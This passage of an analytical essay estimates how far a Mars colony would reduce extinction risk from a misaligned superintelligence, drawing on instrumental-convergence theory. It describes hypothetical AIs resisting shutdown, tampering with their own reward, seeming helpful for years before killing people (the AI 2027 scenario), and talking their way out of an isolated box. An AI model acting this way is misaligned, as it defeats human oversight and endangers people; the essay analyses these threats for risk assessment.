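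Musk expects something closer to indifference from a superintelligence. He thought it would treat people as people treat chimpanzees in a nature reserve, watching from a distance without trying to rule them. If he is right, a Mars colony would probably survive, but so would most people on Earth, and nobody would need a refuge. Indifference could still harm people, though. Chimpanzees are endangered even though hardly anyone set out to exterminate them. The reserves hold those that remain after people cleared their forests to farm and hunted them for meat.

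### The Tablet interview of December 2026

Tablet released its interview with Musk on 1 December 2026, as the first episode of the podcast *God Coded*. Giatti reports in *Were humans created in God's image?* that the host, Liel Leibovitz, asked on what grounds anyone could call human consciousness superior to a very advanced AI's. The case for a human colony needs an answer, because if a machine's consciousness is worth just as much, consciousness could survive without any people. Musk replied that there was a "good chance" God had created humans in his image, then talked about how remarkable the human hand is. This doesn't really answer the question, but it fits what he told Page in 2013, that he was simply for humanity.

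When Musk listed natural disasters, world war and uncontrolled AI as threats to civilization, he again said "not zero" and gave no figure. Коммерсантъ applies the phrase to the three threats together, but the headline of Sina's *马斯克：AI失控毁灭人类，可能性并非为零* (2026) applies it to AI alone.

His remedy was the off-world archive of human knowledge. Perfil's *El curioso plan de Elon Musk para guardar todo el saber humano* (2026) describes durable physical archives, engraved in stone or something similar, while InternetUA writes that he hasn't explained what medium he would use or how later generations would access the contents. Stone would at least be readable without a working computer. According to InfoVaticana's *Elon Musk* (2026), Musk also said that even if this civilization falls, there will be another rise as long as a core of people remains.

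The archive and surviving core that Musk proposed would be good protection against a dark age, and probably against a world war, because those threats eventually end and survivors could then recover. Musk put AI on the same list, but his remedy would do much less against a misaligned superintelligence. It would already have the knowledge in the archive, and if it was still running, it could prevent the recovery.

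Musk also said the future he would most like to see is the one in Banks's *Culture* novels, where superintelligent machines look after humans and help them flourish. He argued that humans should remain as a last safety backstop for digital intelligence, because nobody yet knows how robust it is, while humans are at least resilient and well adapted to conditions on Earth. This reverses the insurance argument by making humanity the backup. An AI that accepted this reasoning would have a motive to keep people alive. But the reasoning relies on how well people cope with conditions on Earth, and on Mars they would depend on machines to breathe.

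## Would a superintelligence have a reason to go after a Mars colony?

A superintelligence would probably have a reason to go after a Mars colony if its goal had already led it to kill everyone on Earth. Many goals that would lead it to do that require more matter and energy than one planet holds, or give it a reason to kill any survivors who could interfere. But some goals would leave the colony alone, and the theorems people cite on this question settle less than one might hope.

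### Why different goals lead to similar plans

In *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a March 2008 lecture, the computer scientist Steve Omohundro described a robot whose only goal is to win chess games. It can't win while it is off, so it will try to stop people from switching it off. More computers would help it play better, so it will try to get more, and it has no built-in reason to avoid hurting people in the process. Nobody has to program either behaviour into it. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2007), the paper behind the lecture, he called such tendencies "drives" and expected them in advanced AI of any design unless the designers explicitly counteract them.

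The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the idea its usual name, instrumental convergence, in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). He argued that some means would help with a wide range of final goals and situations, and that many intelligent agents would therefore probably pursue them. He listed staying in existence, keeping one's goals unchanged, becoming smarter, improving technology and acquiring resources. He also argued that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, so a superintelligence might want only to calculate the digits of pi. Even that AI would want more computers, and more matter and energy to build and run them.

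Bostrom suggested in his 2014 book *Superintelligence* that this gives grounds for fearing that building such a machine would, by default, lead to existential catastrophe. The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow notes in *Instrumental Divergence* that Bostrom hedged the claim and never set out the full argument.

### Three motives for going to Mars

The first motive is to get raw material, and the planet would provide far more of it than the city. Mars has about 11 percent of Earth's mass, so an AI that had already turned Earth into paperclips could make about 11 percent more by doing the same to Mars. If its goal were to make as many paperclips as possible, it would have a reason to do this no matter how many it had already made.

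Taking Mars apart would require roughly 5 × 10³⁰ joules, assuming the planet has uniform density. The Sun gives off that much energy in about three and a half hours. Per kilogram, Mars would take about a fifth as much energy as Earth because its gravity is weaker. The Moon, Mercury and the asteroids would take even less, so an AI probably wouldn't start with Mars. But an AI prepared to take Earth apart would have no obvious reason to stop before reaching Mars.

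The AI would not need malice to kill the colonists, who would die if it used the ground beneath them. It might not even have to touch Mars. If it surrounded the Sun with solar collectors inside Mars's orbit, the planet would go dark, and the colonists would freeze unless they had enough nuclear power to do without sunlight.

The second motive is that the colonists might interfere. Bostrom writes that human beings "might constitute potential threats." A million people struggling to keep their air clean would pose little threat to a superintelligence, but an AI with a long-lasting goal would also consider how powerful they could become. At 1 percent growth a year, the colony would go from a million people to eight billion in about 900 years.

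The third motive is to stop the colonists from building a rival AI, and it applies even if the superintelligence has no use for Mars itself. The colonists would come from a civilization that had just built a superintelligence, and they would probably have brought computers and much of the published research. A second superintelligence with a different goal would compete for the same matter and energy. It could become dangerous within years, which makes this motive more urgent than the first two.

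### What the theorems prove

*Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) tests the first motive in a simple mathematical model. The model divides the universe into regions, and the agent assigns a value to the final state of each one. The agent can take resources from one region and use them in another. Suppose it is indifferent to what happens in some region, which could stand for Mars. If it can extract more resources there than it uses to get them, and can do better elsewhere only with the surplus, then every optimal plan involves taking resources from that region.

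An agent that cares a little about the region will still interfere whenever using the region's resources gains it more elsewhere than it could lose in the region. The most it could lose there is the difference in value, by its own standards, between the best and worst things that could happen to the region.

But "interfere" here only means taking some resources, and a single mine on the far side of Mars would count. The paper's bleaker result comes from a toy universe, where the agent burns all or nearly all of the region it doesn't care about. Benson-Tilsen and Soares also answer the objection that a powerful AI would find plenty of energy elsewhere and leave people alone. They argue that the AI could take that energy and people's resources too, and would leave people alone only if taking their resources used up more than it gained. They think this unlikely for Earth, partly because Earth's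 surface is rich in living matter that an AI could burn. Mars has none outside the colony, so the argument is weaker there until the AI has a use for the planet itself.

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, studied what an agent with an unknown goal would tend to do. In their model, the world is a finite set of states, the agent's actions move it between states, and each state gives it a reward. They defined a state's power, roughly, as the average reward per step the agent could get from there by acting perfectly, averaged over many possible goals.

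Suppose each state has a random reward between 0 and 1. An agent that is permanently off stays in one state, so it gets 1/2 on average. An agent that can choose between two states and stay in the better one gets 2/3 on average, and with 99 states to choose from it gets 0.99.

"Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power" takes an arbitrary goal and shuffles which states carry which rewards. If one action opens up all the options of another and more, then under certain conditions it is optimal for at least as many of the shuffled goals as the other action is. Being switched off leaves an agent with no options, so optimal agents tend to avoid it. In the game Pac-Man, most ways of assigning rewards favour staying alive, even though most of them look nothing like the real scoring.

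This gives some support to the second motive, since colonists who could switch the AI off would be a problem for most of the goals in the model, but it doesn't show that the AI would take Mars. Turner and colleagues only conjectured that optimal agents tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others, and wrote that they did not yet formally understand when power-seeking disempowers other agents. Their proofs also assume a finite world with convenient symmetries and an agent that always acts optimally, though Turner's later thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), extends the results to nearly optimal agents.

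### Gallow's and Thorstad's objections

Gallow argues that an AI won't necessarily pursue something just because it would be useful. Being a billionaire would help him achieve his ends, but he isn't trying to become one, because the money isn't worth the effort to him. Similarly, an AI that only wants to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible would be irrational to stop and gather resources first.

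He then imagined a superintelligence with desires drawn at random from all possible desires. He proved that in a one-off choice between any two actions, it is equally likely to prefer either. But he also found biases towards actions that leave less to chance, towards keeping its present desires, and towards choices that bring more choices later. He found no bias towards survival or resources. An AI that likes having more choices might play Russian roulette repeatedly, because each round it survives brings another choice.

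If Gallow's random desires were a good model of a real AI, an AI choosing only between removing the colony and leaving it alone would be equally likely to do either. But the odds depend on how one lists the options. If the AI were choosing among four equally likely uses for Mars, and only one left the colony standing, the colony's chance of survival would fall to a quarter.

A better reply is that real options have physical requirements. In Gallow's model, actions are little more than labels with consequences attached, so matter and energy aren't inherently useful for later choices. In the solar system, an agent with more of both can do more things later, so a bias towards future choices will often favour gathering resources. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, finds some truth in the claim that power is useful for most goals, but doubts how much the claim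 predicts, because an agent's options can't always be ranked by how much power they bring.

Thorstad (2026) argues in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* that even a proof that AIs tend to seek power would not be enough to justify expecting a catastrophe. Most people want money, but few would rob a bank, and fewer still want to rule the world. Someone who expects a catastrophe must also show that AIs would want power so much, and care so little about people, that they would permanently disempower humanity to get it.

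Thorstad also objects to the way Turner and colleagues' theorems rely on counting states. He imagines designers replacing the "off" state with Dreamland, a huge network of harmless states that an agent can never leave. By the logic of the theorems, most agents should now choose to enter. If that seems absurd because a clever agent would see that the states are all much alike, then the number of states is a poor guide to what an agent will do. He makes the same point about people, using himself as the example. If the values he places on helping, robbing, blackmailing and murdering an old lady were shuffled, most of the possible orderings would make him a criminal, but it isn't just luck that he helps her.

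I think Thorstad is right about the counting, and that the theorems alone are not enough to predict an attack on Mars. But even without the counting, an AI would have the material motive if it could achieve its goal more fully with more matter. That is true of many things people might ask a machine to produce.

His other evidence is less convincing. He asked the language model GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours for experiments in order to cure cancer quickly, and it refused for sensible moral reasons. This shows that the model can recognise what people would object to, but it is much weaker evidence of what a far more capable system would do once nobody could stop it.

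Both philosophers mainly argue that a superintelligence might never destroy humanity. But *m*, the probability that the AI has a harmful motive towards the colony, applies only after everyone on Earth is dead. An AI with decent values or modest ambitions would rarely kill everyone on Earth, so these objections lower the chance of a catastrophe on Earth much more than they lower *m*.

### Removing the colony, or sparing it

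An AI with no use for Mars could still have a reason to remove the colonists, because they might threaten it or build a rival AI. Suppose that removing them would reduce what the AI could ever achieve by a share *k*, and that leaving them alone carries a probability *q* of losing a share *L* to them or their AI. If it cares nothing for the colonists, it does better by removing them whenever *q* × *L* is greater than *k*. For example, if an attack would use up a billionth of the total and a rival could ruin everything, any *q* above one in a billion is reason enough to attack.

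The AI could also lower *q* without killing anyone, by watching the colony and blocking only the work that might lead to a rival. If that takes no more resources than an attack and is as reliable, the calculation no longer favours killing the colonists. But to be sure of stopping a rival, the AI might have to disable the colony's computers, and the colonists would need many of them to keep their air breathable.

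Shulman (2010) argues in *Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and catastrophic risks* that whether an AI attacks people depends on whether it expects to gain more from conflict than from cooperation, and that an AI unsure of winning has less motive to fight. These considerations could restrain an AI that still depends on human workers and power stations. They would give Mars little protection after Earth had fallen, because the AI would be much stronger and a young city would have little to sell. In Benson-Tilsen and Soares's model, the agent likewise trades only while trade gains it more than force would.

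The colonists' best hope may be that sparing them would take so few resources. Mars receives about one part in 18 billion of the Sun's light. If the AI wanted the planet, it could move the people into a space habitat. Even at a generous thousand tonnes of material per person, a habitat for a million people would need less than two trillionths of Mars's mass. An AI that cared about humans even slightly might give up that much, perhaps because its training on human writing left it with some regard for them. Bostrom mentions the stranger possibility that the AI might suspect it was in a simulation run by another superintelligence. It might then spare people in case the simulator approved of mercy, though it would have to guess what the simulator wanted.

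Sparing Earth, like sparing a Mars colony, would have taken few of the AI's resources. Earth receives about one part in two billion of the Sun's light, and the AI could have kept some people alive there with far less. If it killed everyone on Earth anyway, it probably gave human lives almost no weight or thought the survivors would be dangerous.

The one fairly hopeful exception is a case where the AI kills people on Earth during a struggle for control, when sparing them is risky, and becomes secure only afterwards. It could then be generous at little risk, and a colony that had been out of the way during the struggle would still be there to benefit.

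### Four hypothetical AIs

An AI that wants to produce as much as possible of something, whether paperclips or digits of pi, would almost certainly displace the colony, because it would eventually want the planet or the sunlight. It might attack earlier if it thought the colonists could get in its way. Bostrom points out that an AI that cares less about the distant future could still find later expansion worthwhile, because it would also care less about the downsides it would face then.

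Even an AI that wants exactly 32 paperclips might not stop once it has made them. Bostrom notes that if it is trying to maximize the probability that it has succeeded, it could keep using resources to check its count, and then to check the checks, as long as this didn't interfere with anything else it cared about. A small goal can also last forever. Arbital's *Instrumental convergence* describes a superintelligence that only wants to keep a single button pressed. Such an AI might attack Mars to protect the button. An AI that stops once it is 99.9 percent confident of success would probably ignore the colony, but it could still be dangerous, because building a second, more ambitious AI might be an easy way to reach that confidence.

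The third AI cares only about Earth, which it wants to reshape into a tetrahedron. Bostrom argues that an AI with purely local concerns would still use resources from elsewhere, both to work out better plans for its home planet and to defend it. The colony's purpose as a refuge is to send people back to resettle Earth, and the AI would have good reason to stop them, so it would probably attack. It would leave the colony alone only if its goal ruled out acting beyond Earth, or if it judged that the colonists could never come back in force.

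A fourth kind of AI eventually stops acting. Gallow's milk-delivery AI might stop because it has finished the job. *Non-Evolutionary Superintelligences Do Nothing, Eventually* (Menezes 2016) argues that every designed superintelligence will end up inactive because it will change how it scores itself. Menezes imagines a program that solves a sliding-tile puzzle and gets 100 points minus one for each move. It can solve the puzzle in two moves and score 98, or it can rewrite its scoring rule to give infinity whatever happens. It rewrites the rule, and then has no reason to move another tile. Menezes thinks no human safeguard could stop a superintelligence from doing this. A colony would be safe from the superintelligence once it had done so.

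Omohundro had given a good answer to this in his 2008 lecture. A robot whose goal is a high number in its internal win counter will tamper with the counter, but a robot whose goal is to win actual games won't, because tampering wins no games. Menezes's program changes its rule only because it scores the change by the new rule. An AI that does control its own reward may try to keep that control for as long as possible, which would give it the same reason to guard against interference as the AI with the button.

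Menezes also allows two exceptions. Systems that arise through evolution would aim to persist, and a designed superintelligence might start an evolutionary process before it rewrote its own goal. He thinks stronger safeguards against rewriting could make a designed superintelligence more dangerous, because it would have more time to start that process.

The table gives rough guesses for the four cases. The last column assumes that the AI has already killed everyone on Earth.

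| What the AI wants | What happens to the colony | Chance that it kills everyone on Earth | Chance of a harmful motive towards Mars |
|---|---|---|---|
| As much as possible of something | Displaced, or attacked first | 0.9 | 0.99 |
| Something it can fully achieve | Attacked if the AI keeps seeking certainty, otherwise ignored | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Only a certain state of Earth | Probably attacked | 0.8 | 0.7 |
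| Something that lets it stop acting | Ignored | 0.05 | 0.1 |

If all four kinds are equally likely, the last column averages about 0.57. But most of the kinds that would leave Mars alone would also have spared Earth, so weighting each kind by its chance of having killed everyone on Earth raises *m* to about 0.78.

These guesses could easily be wrong, and *m* is sensitive to them. If the AI that cares only about Earth has a 0.2 chance of a harmful motive instead of 0.7, *m* falls to about 0.59. If nine in ten superintelligences want as much as possible of something, and the other three kinds share the rest equally, *m* rises to about 0.97. Since *c* can't be higher than *m*, a Mars city would remove at least 40 percent of the risk from AI in the first case, but might remove only 3 percent in the second. The AI's abilities and the colony's defences are the same in both cases.

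## Could it reach Mars?

A superintelligence could almost certainly reach Mars, because people have been landing working machines there since 1976, with rockets and computers that a superintelligence could improve on. Distance would still limit how soon anything arrived. How much the delay helps the colonists depends on what the AI sends and what they can do with the time.

### Distance, launch windows and travel time

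NASA's *Mars Fact Sheet* (Williams, 2007) gives Mars's distance from Earth as between 55.7 million and 401.3 million km. Radio signals travel at the speed of light, about 300,000 km a second, so they take between about 3 and 22 minutes to cross that distance. This time is called the light delay.

Launch windows to Mars recur about every 26 months because Earth orbits the Sun faster than Mars does. Earth takes 365 days to complete an orbit, moving 0.986 degrees a day, while Mars takes 687 days, moving 0.524 degrees a day. Earth therefore gains 0.462 degrees on Mars each day and laps it about every 780 days, so the alignment that suits a flight recurs at that interval.

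The lowest-energy path to Mars takes about 260 days. *Let's Go to Mars! Calculating Launch Windows*, a school lesson from NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, derives this from Kepler's third law. The spacecraft coasts along half of an ellipse around the Sun, from Earth's orbit at one end to Mars's orbit at the other. If Earth's distance from the Sun is 1, Mars's is 1.52, and half the ellipse's long axis is their average, 1.26. Kepler's law says the square of the orbit's period in years equals the cube of 1.26, which is about 2. A full orbit therefore takes √2, or 1.41 years, which is 517 days, and the trip takes half that, or 259 days. Mars moves 136 degrees in that time while the spacecraft moves 180, so Mars has to be 44 degrees ahead of Earth at launch.

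Only the light delay is a fixed limit. The other two figures are for the route that uses the least fuel, and a rocket with more fuel can improve on them. *Communication Delays, Disruptions, and Blackouts for Crewed Mars Missions*, a NASA analysis, puts most crewed trips at 180 to 360 days each way, with occasional opportunities for 120-day trips.

### Why these limits bind people more than machines

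Astronauts who take the lowest-energy path to Mars have to wait there 455 days before they can return the same way, according to MIT's *Comparison of Hohman and Free Return Transfer* (2000). The whole expedition takes 973 days. Without recycling, each person would need almost five tonnes of food, water and oxygen, at roughly 5 kg a day. They would also need shelter from radiation and a vehicle for the return trip. A machine needs none of this and can be switched off for most of the journey.

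A machine can also withstand much higher acceleration than a human crew. Astronauts usually feel three or four times normal gravity during a launch, while the electronics in guided artillery shells survive more than 10,000 times. This tolerance saves little time in transit, since a spacecraft coasts for nearly the whole trip. It matters more on arrival, because a machine that can survive hard braking and a hard landing can take faster paths that would injure a crew.

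An AI could also launch spacecraft early and have them wait in space until the planets line up. NASA (2026) reported in November that its two small ESCAPADE probes had left for Mars after waiting this way for about a year. NASA explains that future missions using this kind of trajectory could launch "nearly anytime" and queue in space for their departure. An AI with only a few launch pads could therefore launch one spacecraft after another for two years, then send them all to Mars in the same window. People could do this too, but they would need food and air and would absorb radiation throughout the wait.

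### Hardware by rocket

An AI that took over Earth after Musk had built his city would probably already have a rocket industry to use. Musk's 10,000 passenger flights, spread over about 18 to 46 launch windows, would send roughly 200 to 550 ships to Mars in each one, not counting cargo flights. A world that could settle Mars on this scale would have the ships, launch sites and fuel plants that an AI would need to follow the settlers. A small research base would not require such a large industry, but its crew would die without supplies from Earth.

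The AI could build an army on Mars by landing a few machines far from the city and having them mine, build and copy themselves. Mars has 145 million square kilometres of surface, about as much as all the land on Earth, according to ESA's *Facts about Mars*. A city of a million people would have 145 square kilometres to watch for each inhabitant. Satellites would help, but the colonists would have to spot the landing site while it was still small.

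No one has yet built a factory that can copy itself from raw rock, so this plan is more speculative than the flight. But the AI wouldn't need such a factory if it was willing to keep sending ships.

### Software by radio

A small program could reach Mars within minutes of transmission. A large one would take longer to send. A trillion bytes would take about 22 hours at 100 million bits a second, which is still hundreds of times faster than a rocket.

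But as Rendall objected, a signal does nothing unless a computer on Mars runs it. A city with a single radio and a careful operator could prevent that fairly easily. But a million people would probably want something like the internet, with automatic updates and constant traffic from Earth. Engineers are already working on it. The IETF's *IP in Deep Space* (2026), an unfinished draft from the body that sets internet standards, deals with the long delays and interruptions on links such as the one between Earth and Mars.

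The colonists might try to inspect whatever came in and keep only the harmless parts. Hippke and Learned (2018) considered this for messages from aliens in *Interstellar communication. IX. Message decontamination is impossible* and concluded that nobody could be certain of making a complex message safe. People can decode a simple picture or a plain text on paper, where it can harm them only through what it means. Anything much longer needs a computer to display it, and if the sender has compressed it, the instructions for unpacking it are themselves a program. Even a document written in TeX, the typesetting system many mathematicians use, can contain a program, because TeX is a full programming language.

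Hippke and Learned imagine people running an alien AI on an isolated computer on the Moon, with fusion bombs ready to destroy it. The AI offers a cure for cancer for 10 percent more computing capacity, which seems a reasonable trade. Later it talks to a guard whose daughter is dying. They argue that if the AI has some chance of getting out in any given period, it will get out eventually.

That conclusion assumes that the chance doesn't shrink towards zero as the keepers learn, and that they keep talking to the AI. Hippke and Learned still favour reading an alien message, because they think the risk is very small and the possible benefit very large. But if the message came from an AI that had just killed everyone on Earth, the colonists would do best to delete it unread, whatever it offered.

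### Damage from a distance

An impact could also kill the colonists, even with no hostile machine or program working on Mars. Without air resistance, an object falling to Mars from far away would hit at no less than the planet's escape velocity of 5.03 km a second. At that speed, each kilogram carries about 12.7 million joules, three times the energy in a kilogram of TNT. A 100-tonne ship that failed to brake would hit with the energy of about 300 tonnes of TNT. Kinetic energy rises with the square of speed, so doubling the speed would quadruple that.

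An impact of that size on Earth would be a local disaster, but people a few kilometres away would still have air to breathe. Mars offers much less protection, with only about 170 kg of air above each square metre of ground, compared with more than 10 tonnes on Earth. Smaller objects can therefore reach the ground, and they lose less speed on the way.

The bigger difference is that settlers would have to live in pressurised habitats. Williams gives the surface pressure on Mars as 6.36 millibars, against about 1,013 at sea level on Earth. If the colonists kept the air inside at Earth's pressure, it would push outwards with about 10 tonnes on every square metre of wall. Losing a roof on Earth would leave someone cold and wet, but on Mars they would pass out within about 15 seconds.

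The danger from a puncture depends on its size. In a sealed hall of 100,000 cubic metres, a hole 3.5 cm across would take about six days to let out nearly two thirds of the air, leaving plenty of time to find and patch it. A one-square-metre hole would let out the same amount in eight minutes. Builders could divide the city into many sealed sections and bury them, which they might do anyway because of radiation. One crashing ship would then kill the people in one neighbourhood but not destroy the rest of the city.

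But all of those sections need power, oxygen and heat, and the machinery that provides them would be hard to duplicate in every section. People in a city on Earth that loses its power stations can still breathe the air, burn wood or leave, but on Mars the same loss would eventually kill even those whose walls were intact. An attacker who wanted only to end the colony would therefore have to destroy much less than one who wanted to kill everyone on Earth.

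### Warning time and interception

A country under attack by intercontinental missiles may have half an hour's warning. The colonists would have 259 days if the attack came by the lowest-energy path, and probably months even if it came faster. In *Why a Mars colony would lead to a first strike situation*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, commenters disagree about how much this warning would help. The discussion starts from an essay by Forrest Landry, who predicts that Earth and Mars would each become unable to track the other's weapons, and that one of them would eventually strike first. One commenter answers that defence would be easier than attack, because an approaching fleet would be in view for days or months. Another points out that a single ship could release thousands of warheads and decoys while it was still far away. The reply is that an attacker must choose between stealth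 and speed, since reaching a high speed takes either a lot of energy or a lot of time.

This trade-off would restrain a human attacker more than a machine. A patient superintelligence could choose stealth and send small, cold, unlit objects on slow paths that took years. The colonists would have the best chance of spotting them at launch, when the engines were firing, but there would be gaps in their coverage. Every 26 months the Sun comes between the planets. McBrayer and colleagues calculate that Mars, as seen from Earth, then spends an average of 12 days within 2 degrees of the Sun and 67 days within 10 degrees. Radio links degrade during those 12 days, and a telescope on Mars would have to point almost straight at the Sun to see Earth. A relay station ahead of or behind Earth in its orbit could provide a view around the Sun, with about five minutes of added delay, but the colonists would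 have to trust the station.

Ordinary traffic from Earth is a more serious problem. Warning time starts when the colonists realize they have an enemy, and by then the attack might be on its way as cargo. If Earth fell soon after a launch window, hundreds of ships could be in flight, many carrying families. To be safe, the colonists would have to turn them all away, including ships with their own relatives aboard.

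A sideways push of less than a metre per second, 100 days before arrival, would be enough to make an unpowered spacecraft on a typical path miss Mars. The same effect is why people could probably defend a planet against an asteroid if they found it early. Unlike an asteroid, though, a spacecraft with fuel can correct its course after the push.

From then on, the outcome depends on which side can build more. If industry is roughly proportional to population, an AI that captured Earth's factories intact would start with about 8,000 times the colony's capacity. Even if the AI's capacity didn't grow, the colony would have to double its own about 13 times to catch up. The colonists would also have to stop nearly everything the AI sent, because it would need only a few successes.

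Refusing signals is the most reliable defense against a cleverer opponent, because a receiver with no power can't run a program, however well the AI plans. But everyone on Mars would have to refuse permanently, including people who wanted to know whether anyone on Earth was still alive. If there were a 1 percent chance each year that somebody listened and ran what they received, the chance of it happening within a century would be 63 percent. Warning time is less reliable, since the AI can choose how much to give, and interception is the least reliable, because it depends directly on engineering and production.

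### The delay that factories impose

An AI that had just defeated humanity would still face physical limits. It would need steel, fuel, electricity and working launch sites, and concrete would still take time to set, however fast the AI could think. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) complains that people have thought hard about how capable AI might become, but have rarely worked out how difficult particular technologies are to build, even for a superintelligence. That is a strong objection to assuming that an AI would have molecular factories within a year.

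That objection is much weaker for Mars, because the trip requires no new technology. Epoch AI suggests estimating what AIs no better than human experts could build, because smarter AIs could build it too. Human experts have already sent spacecraft to Mars, so by this reasoning a superintelligence could too.

The objection is strongest if the AI kills people before it has enough robots to replace them. Human workers keep power stations running and mines open, so without them the AI might lose its electricity within weeks, and the colony could escape. But people can already foresee this mistake, and a superintelligence is supposed to be better at planning than they are. It could make the mistake only if a human attack or a rival AI forced it to act early.

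Binder (2026) estimated in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* that a fully automated economy could double its output about once a year, even with no new technology and no superintelligence. He based this on American data on what each industry buys from the others. Growth would be slower at first, because hardly any of the robots the economy would need exist yet. Electricity generation would take about four years to double and two more to double again.

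Binder assumes that people would still be around during this build-up and thinks factories might even hire more of them at first. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* also starts with AI directing human labourers, and only then moves to robots that build robots. In both accounts, an AI would therefore have a reason to keep people alive until it could replace them. Physical labour might later double in days or weeks, according to Forethought, but growth would still have a ceiling. *The AI industrial explosion, part 4* gives the example of a solar panel that takes 100 megajoules to make and produces 10 megajoules a day. The panel needs ten days to produce as much energy as went into making it, which limits how fast an economy that runs on such panels can grow.

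Most of this could happen before Earth fell, so the colonists might not see it as a delay. In AI 2027, a detailed scenario of a takeover, misaligned AIs spend years being helpful while governments invite them to build robot factories. By the end of 2028, the factories make a million robots a month. The AIs kill nearly everyone in mid-2030. Their machines then spread through the solar system, and by 2035 they have put trillions of tons of planetary material into orbit around the Sun. The scenario is fictional and its dates are aggressive, but the order of events makes sense for any AI that would rather not fight until it is sure to win.

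An AI that waited in this way would need at most one gap between launch windows (780 days) and one flight (259 days) to reach the colony, a little under three years in total. If it had to build its robots afterwards, the delay might be ten years. If a war had wrecked the factories and launch sites, it could be several decades. None of these delays would save the colony unless something else changed, because the AI would not grow old or lose interest.

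Delay helps only if the colonists can use it to change the outcome, and in an arms race it would mostly work against them. At 1 percent growth a year, a city of a million people would have about 1.1 million after a decade. An industry that doubled every year would become about 1,000 times larger in that time. Even if the colonists automated their own factories and grew as fast as the AI, their disadvantage would stay the same.

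A reasonable guess for *a* is therefore 0.98, with most of the remaining 0.02 covering the chance that the AI cripples itself. For *d*, the probability that the colony's defences fail, a guess of 0.9 allows for colonists who shut off their radios and an AI that doesn't think them worth a long siege. Multiplying these by the earlier guess of 0.78 for *m*, the chance of a harmful motive, gives about 0.69 for *c*. A Mars city would then remove about 31 percent of the extinction risk from a misaligned superintelligence. About 22 points of that come from the chance that the AI has no reason to attack, and about 9 from distance and defence together.

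## Would fleeing farther than Mars help?

Fleeing farther than Mars would help very little against a superintelligence that wanted to follow. The nearest star beyond the Sun is about 4.2 light years away, 100,000 times Mars's greatest distance from Earth, but a machine could cover that distance much faster than a ship full of people. The superintelligence might not need to know where the colonists had gone, since it could send a probe to every nearby star.

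People would probably need AI's help to flee that far. Wilkins (2025), in *Google DeepMind CEO Says AI Will Let Us "Colonize the Galaxy"*, quotes Hassabis's prediction that AI at or above human level would let people "travel to the stars and colonize the galaxy", starting in 2030. He was describing a future in which AI goes well, but an AI that could take people to other stars could also travel there on its own.

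### How a machine could spread between galaxies

Armstrong and Sandberg (2013), in *Eternity in six hours*, worked out how a civilization could send machines to every galaxy still within its reach. They were studying the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why nobody has seen any aliens if intelligent life is common, but a superintelligence could use the same plan.

The plan relies on self-replicating probes, spacecraft that build copies of themselves from material they find. A 1980 design for one weighed 500 tonnes and needed 500 years to make a copy. Armstrong and Sandberg assume a weight of 30 grams. They defend this by pointing to the acorn, which weighs about a gram and uses sunlight to grow into a tree that produces more acorns.

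The power comes from taking Mercury apart. Machines start with one square kilometre of solar panels, mine the planet, launch the material into orbit and turn about half of it into mirrors and collectors around the Sun. Each batch takes five years to come into use, and then powers more mining. Growth is exponential, so dismantling the planet takes only 31 years, and most of its mass leaves in the last four.

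Launchers near the Sun then accelerate the probes to between 50 and 99 percent of light speed, so the probes carry fuel only for braking at their destination. The last column of the table shows how long the collectors would take to power every launch if they turned a third of the Sun's light into usable energy and all of that energy went to the launches.

| Braking engine | Share of light speed | Probe's mass at launch | Galaxies within reach | Time to power all launches |
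|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear fission | 50% | 35 tonnes | 116 million | 30 minutes |
| Nuclear fusion | 80% | 15 tonnes | 762 million | 6 hours |
| Antimatter | 99% | 5 kg | 4.1 billion | 2 hours 20 minutes |

With the 500-tonne replicator instead of the 30-gram one, the launches would take about 900 to 11,400 years, which is still very short compared with the age of a galaxy.

The energy calculations use well-established physics, but much of the rest relies on engineering assumptions. Nobody has run an automatic mine on another planet, let alone built a self-copying machine that weighs 30 grams. Armstrong and Sandberg assume that people will eventually be able to do anything nature does, and to automate anything they can do. They think their weakest assumptions are about rocket efficiency and the dust between galaxies. With ten times as many large dust grains, probes would struggle to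 get beyond the Local Group, the small cluster of galaxies that includes the Milky Way.

The launcher looks at least as doubtful. To accelerate a probe to half of light speed at 10,000 times Earth's gravity, a magnetic gun would need a barrel about 142 million km long, nearly the distance from Earth to the Sun. The paper also mentions pushing the probes with lasers or particle beams, which would not require a barrel.

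### Outrunning a pursuer

Catching one ship would be far easier than settling other galaxies. The pursuer would travel for years rather than billions of years, and it wouldn't need to brake, because it could destroy the ship by hitting it. A 30-gram object hitting the ship at 9 percent of light speed would release as much energy as 2,600 tonnes of TNT.

The AI wouldn't need to take Mercury apart to launch a pursuer either. Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, puts the power humanity now controls at about 12 trillion watts. With that much power, a launcher that was 50 percent efficient could accelerate a one-tonne pursuer to 10 percent of light speed in about 21 hours, or to 50 percent in about four weeks.

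Suppose a ship leaves at speed *v*₁, and a pursuer follows *T* years later at a higher speed *v*₂. When the pursuer sets off, the ship is *v*₁ × *T* ahead, and the gap shrinks at a rate of *v*₂ − *v*₁. The pursuer therefore catches the ship after

*t* = *v*₁ × *T* / (*v*₂ − *v*₁) years.

A ship traveling at 1 percent of light speed would be roughly 200 times as fast as the probes people have sent out of the solar system. After a 50-year head start, it would be half a light year away. A pursuer at 10 percent of light speed would catch it in about 5.6 years, and one at 50 percent in about one year. In both cases, the ship would have covered only about an eighth of the distance to the nearest star.

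To stay ahead all the way there, the crew would need a head start of about 382 years over the slower pursuer or 416 years over the faster one. Even then, the pursuer could attack their settlement when it arrived. *Space races* (Sandberg, 2018) uses the same arithmetic to show that a traveller on a long journey can often arrive sooner by waiting for a faster engine. So an AI could spend decades building up its industry before giving chase and lose nothing by the delay.

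The formula assumes that the ship flies straight and that the pursuer can locate it. If the crew changed their sideways speed by one kilometre a second when the pursuer left, the ship would be 177 million km off its old course 5.6 years later. The pursuer would have to keep track of the ship and carry fuel for steering. It would have years to correct for such an early swerve but very little time to correct for one just before impact, so the AI would probably send many pursuers.

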